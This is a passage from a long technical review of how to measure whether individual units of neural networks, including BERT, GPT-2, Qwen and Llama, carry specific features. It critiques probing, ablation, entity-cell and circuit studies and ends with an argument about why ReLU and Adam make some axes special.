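The probe based on normal distributions becomes severely overconfident as units are added, although it tends to have the highest accuracy. The ordinary linear probe is best on the whole vector but does badly when most of its inputs are missing. On six of the 29 combinations, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a new probe for every subset. With 50 random units, the retrained probes scored 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the conditional Poisson probe. Sharing one set of weights among all subsets therefore makes small subsets look less informative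 than they are, which tends to inflate the focality count.

### Ranking the units

Scoring every unit once and taking the top k requires even less computation. Dalvi and colleagues did this in 2019 by training a linear probe on the whole vector and ranking the units by the absolute values of their weights. In the three-unit example, this works better than greedy selection. With enough data, the probe learns weights in the ratio 1 to −2 to 0, so A and B rank highest.

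Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that a classifier's weights are an unreliable guide to how informative each unit is, because the weights also depend on correlations between units, the units' variances and the penalty used in training. If ten units are identical copies, an L2 penalty divides the weight equally among them, and all ten may rank below a less informative unit. Multiplying a unit's activations by ten also divides the weight it needs by ten, although its information is the same.

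In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to rank units. Their method, *k-sparse probing*, trains a new logistic regression on only k chosen units and repeats this for different values of k. M is the smallest k whose probe reaches the required accuracy, provided the best possible units were chosen. One simple ranking uses the difference between a unit's average activation with and without the feature. This difference is zero for unit B, so the ranking would never select it. According to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), ranking by the weights of an L1-penalised probe works better for small k, but the difference in averages generally works better beyond a point between 5 and 10 units.

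Gurnee and colleagues also used a solver that can prove it has found the best k units when k is small. To save time, they first discarded all but the units with the largest differences in averages. The proof therefore covers only the remaining units, which would not include unit B.

### fastText and BERT in 36 languages

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used their probe to compare two older models: fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, and BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the sentence. They tested properties such as tense, number, gender and case, using grammatically labelled sentences in 36 languages. They fitted the probe on one part of the data, chose 50 units greedily on a second part and measured the result on a third.

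With two units, fastText's normalised mutual information averaged 0.306, about twice BERT's. The gap narrowed with more units, to 0.053 at 50. Adding units brought little improvement beyond roughly 10 for fastText and 35 for BERT.

These figures mark where a curve flattens out, whereas a focality count marks where it crosses a fixed threshold. The curve for a representation that contained almost no information could flatten out after one unit. But fastText was ahead on average at both 2 and 50 units, so it would also need fewer units to reach a fixed level of information within that range. In the Indic languages, however, BERT had more of the information in its best two units, and with 50 units it was ahead for animacy, gender and number.

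BERT was still much more focal than the rotated code described earlier. Fifty of BERT's 768 units gave almost the same accuracy as the whole vector, while half of the rotated code's 100 units gave an accuracy of only 75%. The figure of 35 may even be too high, since a probe that fits some units badly will need extra units to compensate.

### Nine properties of sentences

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, came closer to measuring M by setting a threshold. For each property, they had a language model write 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly". They averaged the final-layer vectors of each sentence's words and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. They then ranked the units by a combination of three statistics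 and added them in order until the classifier reached 95% of its accuracy on the whole vector.

| Property | Example of the change | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | is red → could be red | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Polarity | passed → failed | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Quantity | two → several | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Negation | is → is not | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Tense | flows → flowed | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Intensifier | easy → surprisingly easy | 19 | 4 | 347 |
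| Definiteness | the → a | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Voice | won → was won by | 30 | 1 | 263 |
| Synonym | calming → soothing | 392 | 26 | 7 |
| Control | two unrelated sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the counts are small, but they vary so much between models that it makes little sense to call a property such as voice focal in general. The counts in the last row are misleading. Nothing distinguishes the first of two unrelated sentences from the second, so a classifier that uses the whole vector is right about half the time, and almost any unit can reach 95% of that accuracy. The synonym row has a similar problem, because the order of two synonyms is arbitrary and a classifier that uses the whole vector is only 60% to 74% accurate.

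The large counts are probably too high, because the ranking mostly scores units one at a time and can easily include many that duplicate each other. A greedy search might reduce the count of 347 considerably. However, Karwa and Singh used the test sentences to decide when to stop, which can also make a count too low. With 400 test sentences, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a chance rise in accuracy can end the search early.

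Some of the counts of 1 may also reflect a different feature. In the examples of factuality, intensifier, voice and negation, the second sentence is always longer than the first. A unit that tracks sentence length could help separate the two sentences without representing any of these properties.

### Searching for single units in a tabular model

Two studies looked for single-unit concepts in TabPFN, the transformer for tables mentioned earlier. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, gave it records from a hospital emergency department and compared 2,304 units with diagnostic codes, such as the code for transport accidents. For each code, they scored a unit by how few other units carried as much information about the code. They defined the unit's *selectivity* for a code as its score for that code divided by the sum of its scores for all codes.

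The highest selectivity was 0.73, and the best pairing of a unit with a code was statistically significant in only two of four prediction tasks. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells. Their first score can't establish focality either, because it is based on rank, and some unit must rank first for every code even if no unit carries much information about it.

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, replaced the rank with the amount of information and tested it more carefully on a newer version of the model. Fewer than 1% of the units were both significantly informative about a code and selective for it. Sparse probes missed the most selective pairs, as expected, since they don't measure selectivity. Neither study reports how accurately the best unit identifies a code, so we can't derive a focality count from them.

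### One unit, or the signs of many?

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, argue that the units of language models can be read one at a time. Their method, *Bag of Dims*, uses only whether each unit is positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, they take 50 example words and select every unit whose sign separates them from the rest of the vocabulary with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on examples and on non-examples) of at least 75%. They then score any other word by the fraction of the selected units that have the expected sign.

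This works very well, with an average area under the ROC curve of at least 0.998 across 175 concepts and four models. But the score is a vote, and in one comparison on Gemma 3 4B, the median number of units voting was 41. Combining many weak votes can give a nearly certain result. If 41 units are each right 75% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 99.97% of the time.

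The best single unit for a concept had an average balanced accuracy of 0.85 to 0.88, depending on the model. Other comparisons in the same paper give 0.76 to 0.84. The best unit for a random set of 50 words averaged only about 0.63 to 0.65, so the units for concepts do carry information about them. A cut-off other than zero might raise their accuracy. Still, M is 1 for a typical concept only if we accept a balanced accuracy of about 0.8, and it is more than 1 if we require 0.95.

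A successful vote doesn't show that the axes are special, either. In the rotated code with 100 units, no unit is right more than 53.2% of the time, but counting the positive units would still identify the feature about 79% of the time. Bag of Dims reads the units one at a time, but it may still need many of them.

### The units of large language models

Gurnee and colleagues applied k-sparse probing to seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested more than 100 features. They read the units of the feed-forward layers just after the nonlinear function, where the basis is privileged. They found that early layers represent features such as the phrase "social security" with several units together, each of which also responds to many unrelated phrases. In middle layers, they found single units that seem dedicated to broader features, such as whether the text is Python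 code. They caution that their methods can't conclusively show that a unit responds to only one feature.

The probes were scored by *precision*, the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of real cases it finds. Together, these scores can hint at what a unit represents. If a unit responds to all political text, a probe for politicians will have high recall and low precision. If a unit responds only to French nouns, a probe for French will have high precision and low recall.

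More recent evidence suggests that single units are more useful than many researchers had assumed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared models' own units with *transcoders*, networks trained to reproduce a layer's output using a few active entries from a longer list. They kept only the most active units for each word and treated a unit's positive and negative activations as separate features. In sparse probing, the models' own units matched or outperformed all eight transcoders tested, on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

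The transcoders consistently did better only at detecting particular two-word phrases. Even there, the models' own units had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.988 over 1,500 phrases. When Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly, it contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time for the transcoders and almost never for the models' own units.

The two results are compatible because the phrases are rare. If a phrase occurs ten times in a million words, an area of 0.988 still means that about 12,000 other words activate the unit more strongly than a typical occurrence does. The unit therefore looks excellent on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, even though most of its strong responses in ordinary text are to other words.

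The phrases may need additional units of their own. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which switches between many alternative groups of units, the strongest response matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

### The best of many noisy units

Searching through hundreds of units will turn up some that look informative by chance. Suppose none of 768 units is related to the feature, and we test each on 100 examples, half of them positive. If each unit has a fixed cut-off, its accuracy averages 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the best of the 768 will typically score about 66%. If we also choose which side of each unit's cut-off counts as positive, the best score rises to about 67%, and if we choose the cut-off too, to about 69%.

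A linear probe can fit noise more easily when it has more units. With 99 noise units, it can perfectly separate any 100 examples, however we label them, as long as no two examples are identical. Using more examples helps. With 10,000, the best single noise unit with a fixed cut-off scores only about 52%. The more general remedy is to choose the units on one set of examples and measure their accuracy on another.

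Permutation tests show how high a unit can score by chance. Knauer and colleagues shuffle the examples' labels, repeat the search and record the highest score from any unit for any concept. They do this many times and accept a real score only if it exceeds nearly all of these maxima. Each time, they apply the same shuffle to every concept's labels, which preserves any relationships between the concepts.

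Researchers sometimes offer stability across training runs as evidence instead. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) trained probes on 9,216 units from all of BERT's layers to distinguish human writing from the output of six text generators. For each generator, between 45 and 62 units were each selected in at least 12 of 15 training runs, and those units alone gave an accuracy of 86.5% to 97.2%. The sets from different runs overlapped at least 150 times as much as random sets would.

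That comparison overstates the evidence, because runs that share training examples also tend to select the same noise. Shuffling the labels and repeating all 15 runs would show how much agreement to expect from noise alone. The accuracy of the stable units is stronger evidence, if the researchers measured it on examples they didn't use to select the units.

### Accuracy that needs no units

For Latin, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, averaged over the grammatical properties. Always giving the most common value would also have scored about 65%, and the normalised mutual information was roughly zero, so they gave more weight to mutual information than to accuracy. Balanced accuracy also avoids this problem, because a constant answer to a yes-or-no question always scores 50%.

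The choice of negative examples also matters. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if the negatives for "is a politician" are random words, a unit that responds to any person's name will do well. If the examples are all names, a unit that responds to anything political will do well. In either case, M might be 1 for the dataset but not for the feature the researcher intended.

### Good probes on badly chosen units

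Antverg and Belinkov objected that studies of individual units often confuse the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. A flexible classifier can get high accuracy from mediocre units, and even the best units can look useless if the classifier is poor. For example, of the two probes in the table above, the one based on normal distributions often had higher accuracy on the same units but much lower mutual information.

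Gurnee and colleagues tried to address the objection by finding provably optimal sets of units for small k. Researchers can also test several rankings with the same classifier and compare them with k units chosen at random.

The lowest-ranked units are worth testing too. Karwa and Singh found that a classifier using only the 100 lowest-ranked units in BERT could still identify quantity with 64% accuracy, and one using those in GPT-2 reached 69%. If the ranking were perfect and only the top few units carried the feature, both figures would be close to 50%.

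### Features with many copies

Copies of a feature leave M unchanged, but they can make a probe's weights misleading. Suppose 100 units each equal y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. Any one of them predicts y correctly 95.2% of the time, so M_0.95 is 1. But a linear probe on the whole vector would spread its weight evenly over all 100, and a researcher who looked only at the weights would conclude the feature was distributed.

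Karwa and Singh found that one unit in GPT-2 was enough to identify factuality, but the 25 units that ranked highest for negation also identified it with 99.75% accuracy. One unit was also enough for voice, and the top 25 units for intensifiers identified voice with 99% accuracy. Either many units carry these properties, or the same few units rank highly for several of them, perhaps because of sentence length.

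Removing the chosen units and counting again would help to distinguish these cases. If M goes from 1 to 40, the feature was concentrated on one unit, but if M is still 1 after a hundred removals, many units carry copies of it.

Comparing the units chosen for two features also requires knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that an ordinary probe doesn't provide this baseline. Two random sets of 30 units out of 768 share 1.2 units on average. Stańczak and colleagues found that the top 30 units for grammatical number overlapped significantly more than chance among Arabic, English, Polish, Portuguese and Russian.

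### A recipe for measuring focality

1. Choose examples that differ in the feature and not in length, topic or anything else that would give the answer away. Balance the classes or use balanced accuracy.
2. Fix the kind of classifier and the threshold θ in advance. Check that θ is well above what a constant answer achieves and that a probe on the whole vector reaches it.
3. Divide the data into three parts, for training the probes, choosing the units and measuring the final accuracy. Keep near-identical sentences in the same part, and use the last part only once.
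4. Test every single unit, and every pair if possible. For larger sets, try greedy selection and at least one ranking, train a new probe on each candidate set, and report the smallest successful set as an upper limit on M.
5. Shuffle the labels and repeat the entire search many times to find out how well noise can do.
6. Rotate the vectors at random and count again. If the count doesn't rise, the network's own axes are nothing special for this feature.
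7. Remove the chosen units and count again to look for copies.
8. Before calling a unit selective, look at what activates it most strongly in ordinary text.

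## Testing whether the network itself uses the unit

The classifier that gives a focality count isn't part of the network. If one unit carried a feature but every weight leading out of that unit were zero, the count would still be 1, even though the unit couldn't affect the network's output.

Something close to this happens in practice. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained ten small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and carry a hidden vector from each step to the next. On each trial, a network received noisy signals about motion and colour and a cue for which to report. Linear regression found one direction in the 256-unit hidden vector that accounted for 77% of the variance in motion, and another that accounted for 76% of the variance in colour. Removing any one of these directions at every step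 changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. If a rotation turned the motion direction into a unit, a probe could read motion fairly well from that unit, but the network would perform almost as well without it.

### Removing a unit and setting it

To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers have to interfere with the unit while the network runs. *Ablation* means removing or changing a unit's activity to see what the network can no longer do. A unit is *necessary* for an ability if removing the unit destroys the ability. It is *sufficient* for a behaviour if setting it to some value produces the behaviour, even when the input alone would not.

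The two tests can give different results. Suppose units A and B are both 1 for praise and −1 for complaint, and the network outputs "praise" if their sum is positive and "complaint" if it is negative.

| Change to unit A | Sum for praise | Sum for complaint | The network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | −2 | always right |
| set to 0 | 1 | −1 | always right |
| set to −3 | −2 | −4 | always "complaint" |
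| multiplied by −3 | −2 | 2 | always wrong |

Unit A isn't necessary, because B carries the same feature. It is sufficient for the answer "complaint" only if the researcher pushes it beyond its usual range, since setting it to −1 for a sentence of praise would produce a tie. The last row shows why the kind of ablation matters. Multiplying the unit's value by a negative number can do great damage even when the network doesn't need the unit, because it replaces correct information with incorrect information.

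Setting a unit to zero can also mislead. Suppose a unit's activation is always 5, and the next layer has adjusted to that value. The unit carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero may still disrupt the next layer. Researchers therefore often replace a unit's activation with its average over many inputs. They also need controls, such as removing the same number of randomly chosen units or testing an unrelated ability, because any large enough disturbance will damage a network.

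### The sentiment unit

The best-known focal unit in a language model comes from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, or about 38 billion bytes of text. It was trained only to predict the next byte, which in English is usually the next character, and received no sentiment labels.

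OpenAI then ran the network on labelled reviews and trained a logistic regression on the 4,096 numbers the network held after the last byte. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units when trained with an L1 penalty, which favours focal solutions. On IMDB film reviews, one unit's values formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

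A single cut-off on this unit classified 92.30% of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. M_0.92 is therefore 1 for these reviews. The unit's value changes as the network reads. In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end.

Radford and colleagues also tested whether the unit affects what the network writes. A network that predicts the next byte can generate text by choosing a byte, adding it to the text and predicting again. When they held the unit at 1, the network wrote favourable reviews, including one that began "Best hammock ever!" When they held it at −1, all the sampled reviews contained complaints, though some also had praise. They suggest this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

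This is good evidence that the unit influences the tone of the text, although Radford and colleagues present samples rather than a measured success rate. It doesn't show that the unit is necessary.

### Can a classifier do without it?

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest used the same network and trained classifiers with and without the sentiment unit. They tested the classifiers on four sets of reviews, and the table shows the percentage classified correctly.

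| Reviews | All 4,096 units | All except the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy on the Stanford reviews rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers did better on the Stanford reviews than the sentiment unit alone.

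Redundancy explains how both sets of results can be true. Suppose 100 units are each right only 54.8% of the time, with independent, normally distributed noise. Each unit's average activations for praise and complaint are then only 0.12 standard deviations from the cut-off, on opposite sides. Adding up the 100 units multiplies this distance by 100 but the noise by only 10, so the averages of the sum are 1.2 standard deviations from the cut-off. The sum is right 88.5% of the time, about the same as the sentiment unit on the Stanford reviews. Real units share many of their errors, so each would have to be more accurate than this for the sum to do as well. Some are much more accurate, and Donnelly and Roegiest found other single units that rival the sentiment unit.

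OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the sentiment unit contains "almost all of the sentiment signal". Radford and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the small gain of 0.58 percentage points when they added the other units. But that gain measures only what the other units add to the sentiment unit. If every other unit carried a perfect copy of its signal, the gain would be zero. The experiments support a low focality count but not the claim that the information is in one place.

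The reply is also limited because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs only after the network had finished reading, so the network still had the unit while it read. In a recurrent network, each unit can affect the others at the next step, so the other units may have received some of their information about sentiment from this one. To test whether the unit is necessary, researchers could hold it at its average value while the network reads and writes, then measure whether the reviews it writes still keep a consistent tone.

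Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the hidden vector depends heavily on the last words of a short text. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The vector after the last byte seems to reflect the sentiment of the most recent words more than that of the whole review.

### Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B

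In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to a modern language model. They looked for units that the model uses to retrieve facts about a particular person, place or other named thing, and called them *entity cells* by analogy with grandmother cells. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and 200 popular entities such as Barack Obama, Paris and *Toy Story*.

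For each entity, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded the units of every feed-forward layer at the last token of the name. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Units differ in their usual levels of activity, so they rescaled each activation a using the unit's mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 general prompts:

z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

They then scored each unit's stability over the prompts about the entity:

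S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

Here ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero. The unit with the highest S became the candidate for that entity. For 99% of the entities, this unit was in layers 0 to 5, although the search covered all 28 layers.

A high score requires a strong and consistent response, but the score can mislead for two reasons. First, Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a unit's two values can be close by luck. A unit with z-values of 10 and 12 scores 11²/1, or 121, while a much weaker unit with values of 3.00 and 3.02 scores 3.01²/0.01, or about 906. Second, the score doesn't compare a unit's responses to different entities, so it can't show that the unit is selective.

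To test whether each candidate unit was necessary, they multiplied its activation by factors from 1 down to −3. Multiplying the Obama unit's activation by −3 lowered the score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but lowered the score for Donald Trump only from 1.0 to 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed the test, which required a substantial loss of recall about the entity without a general breakdown of the model.

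The Trump result rules out general damage as the explanation in that case. But the last row of the table for units A and B also uses a factor of −3, and there the network was wrong every time even though B could have done the job alone. A large loss at −3 therefore shows only that the unit influences recall of the entity. To show that recall depends on the unit, the loss would have to appear at a factor of 0 or when the unit is held at its average.

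The test of sufficiency replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" Yona and colleagues set the hidden vector at X to an average over many entities, then changed one unit to

m + α(v − m)

where m is the unit's average value over entities, v is its value when the name is present, and α is the strength of the injection. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

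The 131 entities that passed the ablation test provided 262 questions. The model answered 109 of them correctly when the real name was present, and the researchers judged the injection only on these. Injecting the right unit produced correct answers to 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for a unit that belonged to another entity. The 109 questions covered 79 entities, and a single unit restored 41 of those entities. Using up to five units restored only one more.

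This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because the unit changes the model's answers in a specific way. Yona and colleagues think the unit specifies an entity and the later layers then retrieve the name of the spouse, so the unit probably doesn't contain the facts themselves.

However, the injections were often far from normal operation. For each entity, the researchers tried nine values of α between 1 and 200 and kept the one that worked best. At 200, the unit departs from its average by 200 times as much as it would if the name were present. Choosing the best of nine also inflates the success rate, but probably not by enough to explain the result. If each value had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed about 15% of the time. The average vector also helps because it already represents X as some kind of entity.

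It is also unclear how exclusive the units are. One unit was the top candidate for both Japan and the Empire of Japan, another for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end with the same word, and the researchers measured activity at the last token, so these units might respond to a word more than to an entity. But the top unit was the same for "Paris" in several scripts, and the same for "FBI" and its full name, so spelling can't be the whole explanation.

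The results were weaker in most other models. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions had the same top unit as the original model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 passed the ablation test. The newer Qwen3-8B gave less consistent results. The table compares the original model with four from other families. In the table, an injection of up to five units counts as successful if the answer becomes at least 30% as probable as it is with the name present, and clearly more probable than under the controls.

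| Model | Entities that passed ablation, out of 200 | Of these, successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

For entities that passed the first test, OLMo did about as well as Qwen2.5 on injection, but ablating a unit in OLMo also reduced recall of the control entity. Yona and colleagues conclude that entity cells depend on the model and caution that even in Qwen2.5, recall of some entities may rely on several units together.

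### Functions that no single unit separates

A network's functions may be separable even when tests on single units fail to separate them. In the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation, sentiment and tense each depended on both units. Setting one rotated unit to zero leaves half the sentences undecided for both features, so accuracy on each falls from 100% to 75% if the network guesses on those. Undoing the rotation first makes it possible to remove sentiment and leave tense intact.

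Saha and colleagues looked for separations of this kind using *double dissociation*, a standard test in neuroscience. Two functions dissociate doubly if damage to one part impairs the first function and spares the second, while damage to another part does the reverse. They measured this with an index:

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the losses in accuracy on the functions that the two ablations target, and c₁ and c₂ are the losses on the functions they should leave unchanged. If the targeted losses are 50 and 40 percentage points and the other losses are 10 and 5, the index is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. For sentiment and tense, ablating the original units gives an index of 0.5, and ablating the rotated ones gives 0.

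They trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that share no computation. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the function softplus, which is near zero for very negative inputs and grows without limit for positive ones. Others used tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1. They divided the hidden vector into parts in three ways and ablated each part while the network ran.

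| How they divided the vector | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| into groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| into groups of axes after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| into groups of axes after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, the researchers sorted units by how much their activity varied in each task, but found no group that separated the tasks. A more thorough search for groups reached only 0.08. The two functions were still partly separable in *subspaces*, each spanned by several directions that combine the activity of multiple units.

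In the networks that reported motion or colour, separating the two functions required an even more flexible transformation. Neither grouping units nor rotating the axes worked, but a general linear map, whose new axes need not be at right angles, reached an index of 0.28 with 15 dimensions for each function. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. The network evidently used more than the single motion direction that a probe could read.

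A flexible map might create a separation that isn't there, so Saha and colleagues repeated the test with random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. Maps trained on shuffled labels reached only 0.01. As expected, the method also failed to separate pairs of tasks that share most of their computation.

They found similar subspaces for content and style in image models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. For those models, they tested only whether inputs that share a property lie close together in the subspace for that property. They didn't ablate the subspaces, so these results show that the information can be read from the models, but not whether the models use it.

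### Circuits made of ordinary units

Most abilities of a language model involve many units in several layers. A *circuit* is a small set of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers can build circuits from ordinary units or from learned features, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder. If ordinary units described the network poorly, circuits built from them should be much larger than circuits built from learned features.

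The earlier evidence suggested that they do. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied how a small model, Pythia-70M, chooses between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 nodes, mostly latents, explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 ordinary units to explain half.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, revisited this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each circuit on two measures that extend sufficiency and necessity to groups of units. Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms:

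faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

"Circuit alone" means replacing every unit outside the circuit with its average, and "nothing" means replacing every unit in the model this way. *Completeness* applies the same formula to the rest of the model after ablating the circuit. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the example with units A and B, a circuit containing only A would score 0.5 on both, because each unit contributes half of the sum.

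Arora and colleagues made the circuits of ordinary units much smaller with two changes. Marks and colleagues had counted any coordinate of an internal vector as a neuron, whether or not it followed a nonlinear function. Arora and colleagues used the units just after the nonlinear function in each feed-forward layer, where the axes are privileged, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from the same layers' outputs. They also used a better method to estimate each unit's contribution. With both changes, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the circuits were about as compact as those built from latents.

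They then traced how the model completes a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Among 257 important units, they picked out 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling just one unit from the capital group could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

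Shabalin and Piotrowski offer a possible reason why learned features have no great advantage here. Many of the features that transcoders learn are copies of ordinary units. In the later layers of the models they tested, these copies made up roughly half or more of all feature activations. They also replaced feed-forward layers with only their most active units, followed by a trained linear correction. This model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model built with transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately. But the units had clear meanings only at their highest activations, and at lower ones they responded to more varied things.

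The benchmark in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) includes a broader comparison of how well different methods locate the variables a model uses in a task. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better than ordinary units. The best method, distributed alignment search, uses supervision to find a suitable subspace. Its success fits the finding that some functions can be separated only across units.

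A compact circuit could still involve different units for each example. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked this on six tasks and five models. For each example, they took the 10% of feed-forward units that contributed most (between 23,000 and 35,000). Only about 4% of these were also in the top 10% for at least half of the other examples of the same task.

Ablating that small recurring set, on the order of a thousand units, did more damage on most tasks than ablating the same number of random units. Ablating a task's own set also reduced accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's set did. One exception was the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence, where ablating the task's own set left accuracy unchanged.

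Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder latents. The latents recurred only slightly more often than the units and were about as specific to their tasks, with a gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for the units.

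## Why training puts some features on single units and spreads others

Training adjusts a network's weights only to reduce errors, and nobody assigns features to units. A feature therefore gets its own unit only if the architecture, the optimiser or the data favours that arrangement, and in some layers none of them does.

### Why some axes are arbitrary

Suppose the next layer uses a hidden vector h only through weighted sums, written Uh, where U is a table of weights. If we rotate h to Rh and replace U with URᵀ, the next layer receives URᵀRh, which equals Uh because Rᵀ undoes R. The network's answers and errors stay the same, so reducing the errors does not favor any one set of axes.

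Plain gradient descent doesn't break the tie, for the same reason that rotating a network's inputs doesn't affect it. An L2 penalty on the weights doesn't break it either, though an L1 penalty would. If the random starting weights favour no direction, a feature is no more likely to end up along an axis than along any other direction. With 100 units, the feature's typical correlation with any one unit would be about 0.1, as in the evenly rotated code.

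### Two ways to break the symmetry

The axes matter when a function acts on each unit separately. The most common example is *ReLU*, which replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the results differ, the next layer's weights can no longer compensate for the rotation.

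ReLU can also favor aligning features with individual units. Suppose the network must compute the absolute values of two features, x₁ and x₂. Two units are enough for the first, because |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁). The graph of |x₁| has a crease where x₁ is zero, and a ReLU unit creates a crease only where its own input is zero. A unit that receives x₁ + x₂ creates a crease where that sum is zero instead, and other units would have to cancel it.

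Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct the list. When the hidden units had no nonlinear function, rotating them made no difference and their weights were hard to interpret. When the researchers applied ReLU to the hidden units, the features lined up with them, and many units carried just one feature.

The optimiser can break the symmetry too. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so on the first step every weight changes by the same amount. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1) whatever axes we use, but Adam moves along (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves along (1, 1) in these axes, which is (1, 0) in the original ones. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of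 axes, although this alone doesn't show that Adam puts recognisable features on them.

### Special axes in transformers

Each layer of a transformer reads from a running vector, the *residual stream*, and adds its output to that vector. Elhage and colleagues expected, from the symmetry argument, that the axes of the residual stream would be arbitrary and that the axes corresponding to individual units inside the feed-forward layers would be special. Arora and colleagues built compact circuits from units just after the nonlinear function, which supports the second prediction.

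In 2023, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested the first prediction in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* and found that it was wrong in practice. If the axes were arbitrary, each coordinate would mix many features and its values would roughly follow a normal distribution. Instead, extreme values appeared far more often than a normal distribution would produce. They ruled out rounding errors and layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector, and tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the optimiser used in training.

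An axis can be special without being focal, since a coordinate with extreme values may not correspond to anything a person could label. The axes can also have little effect, as they did when de Varda and colleagues matched units between language models.

### Three features in two units

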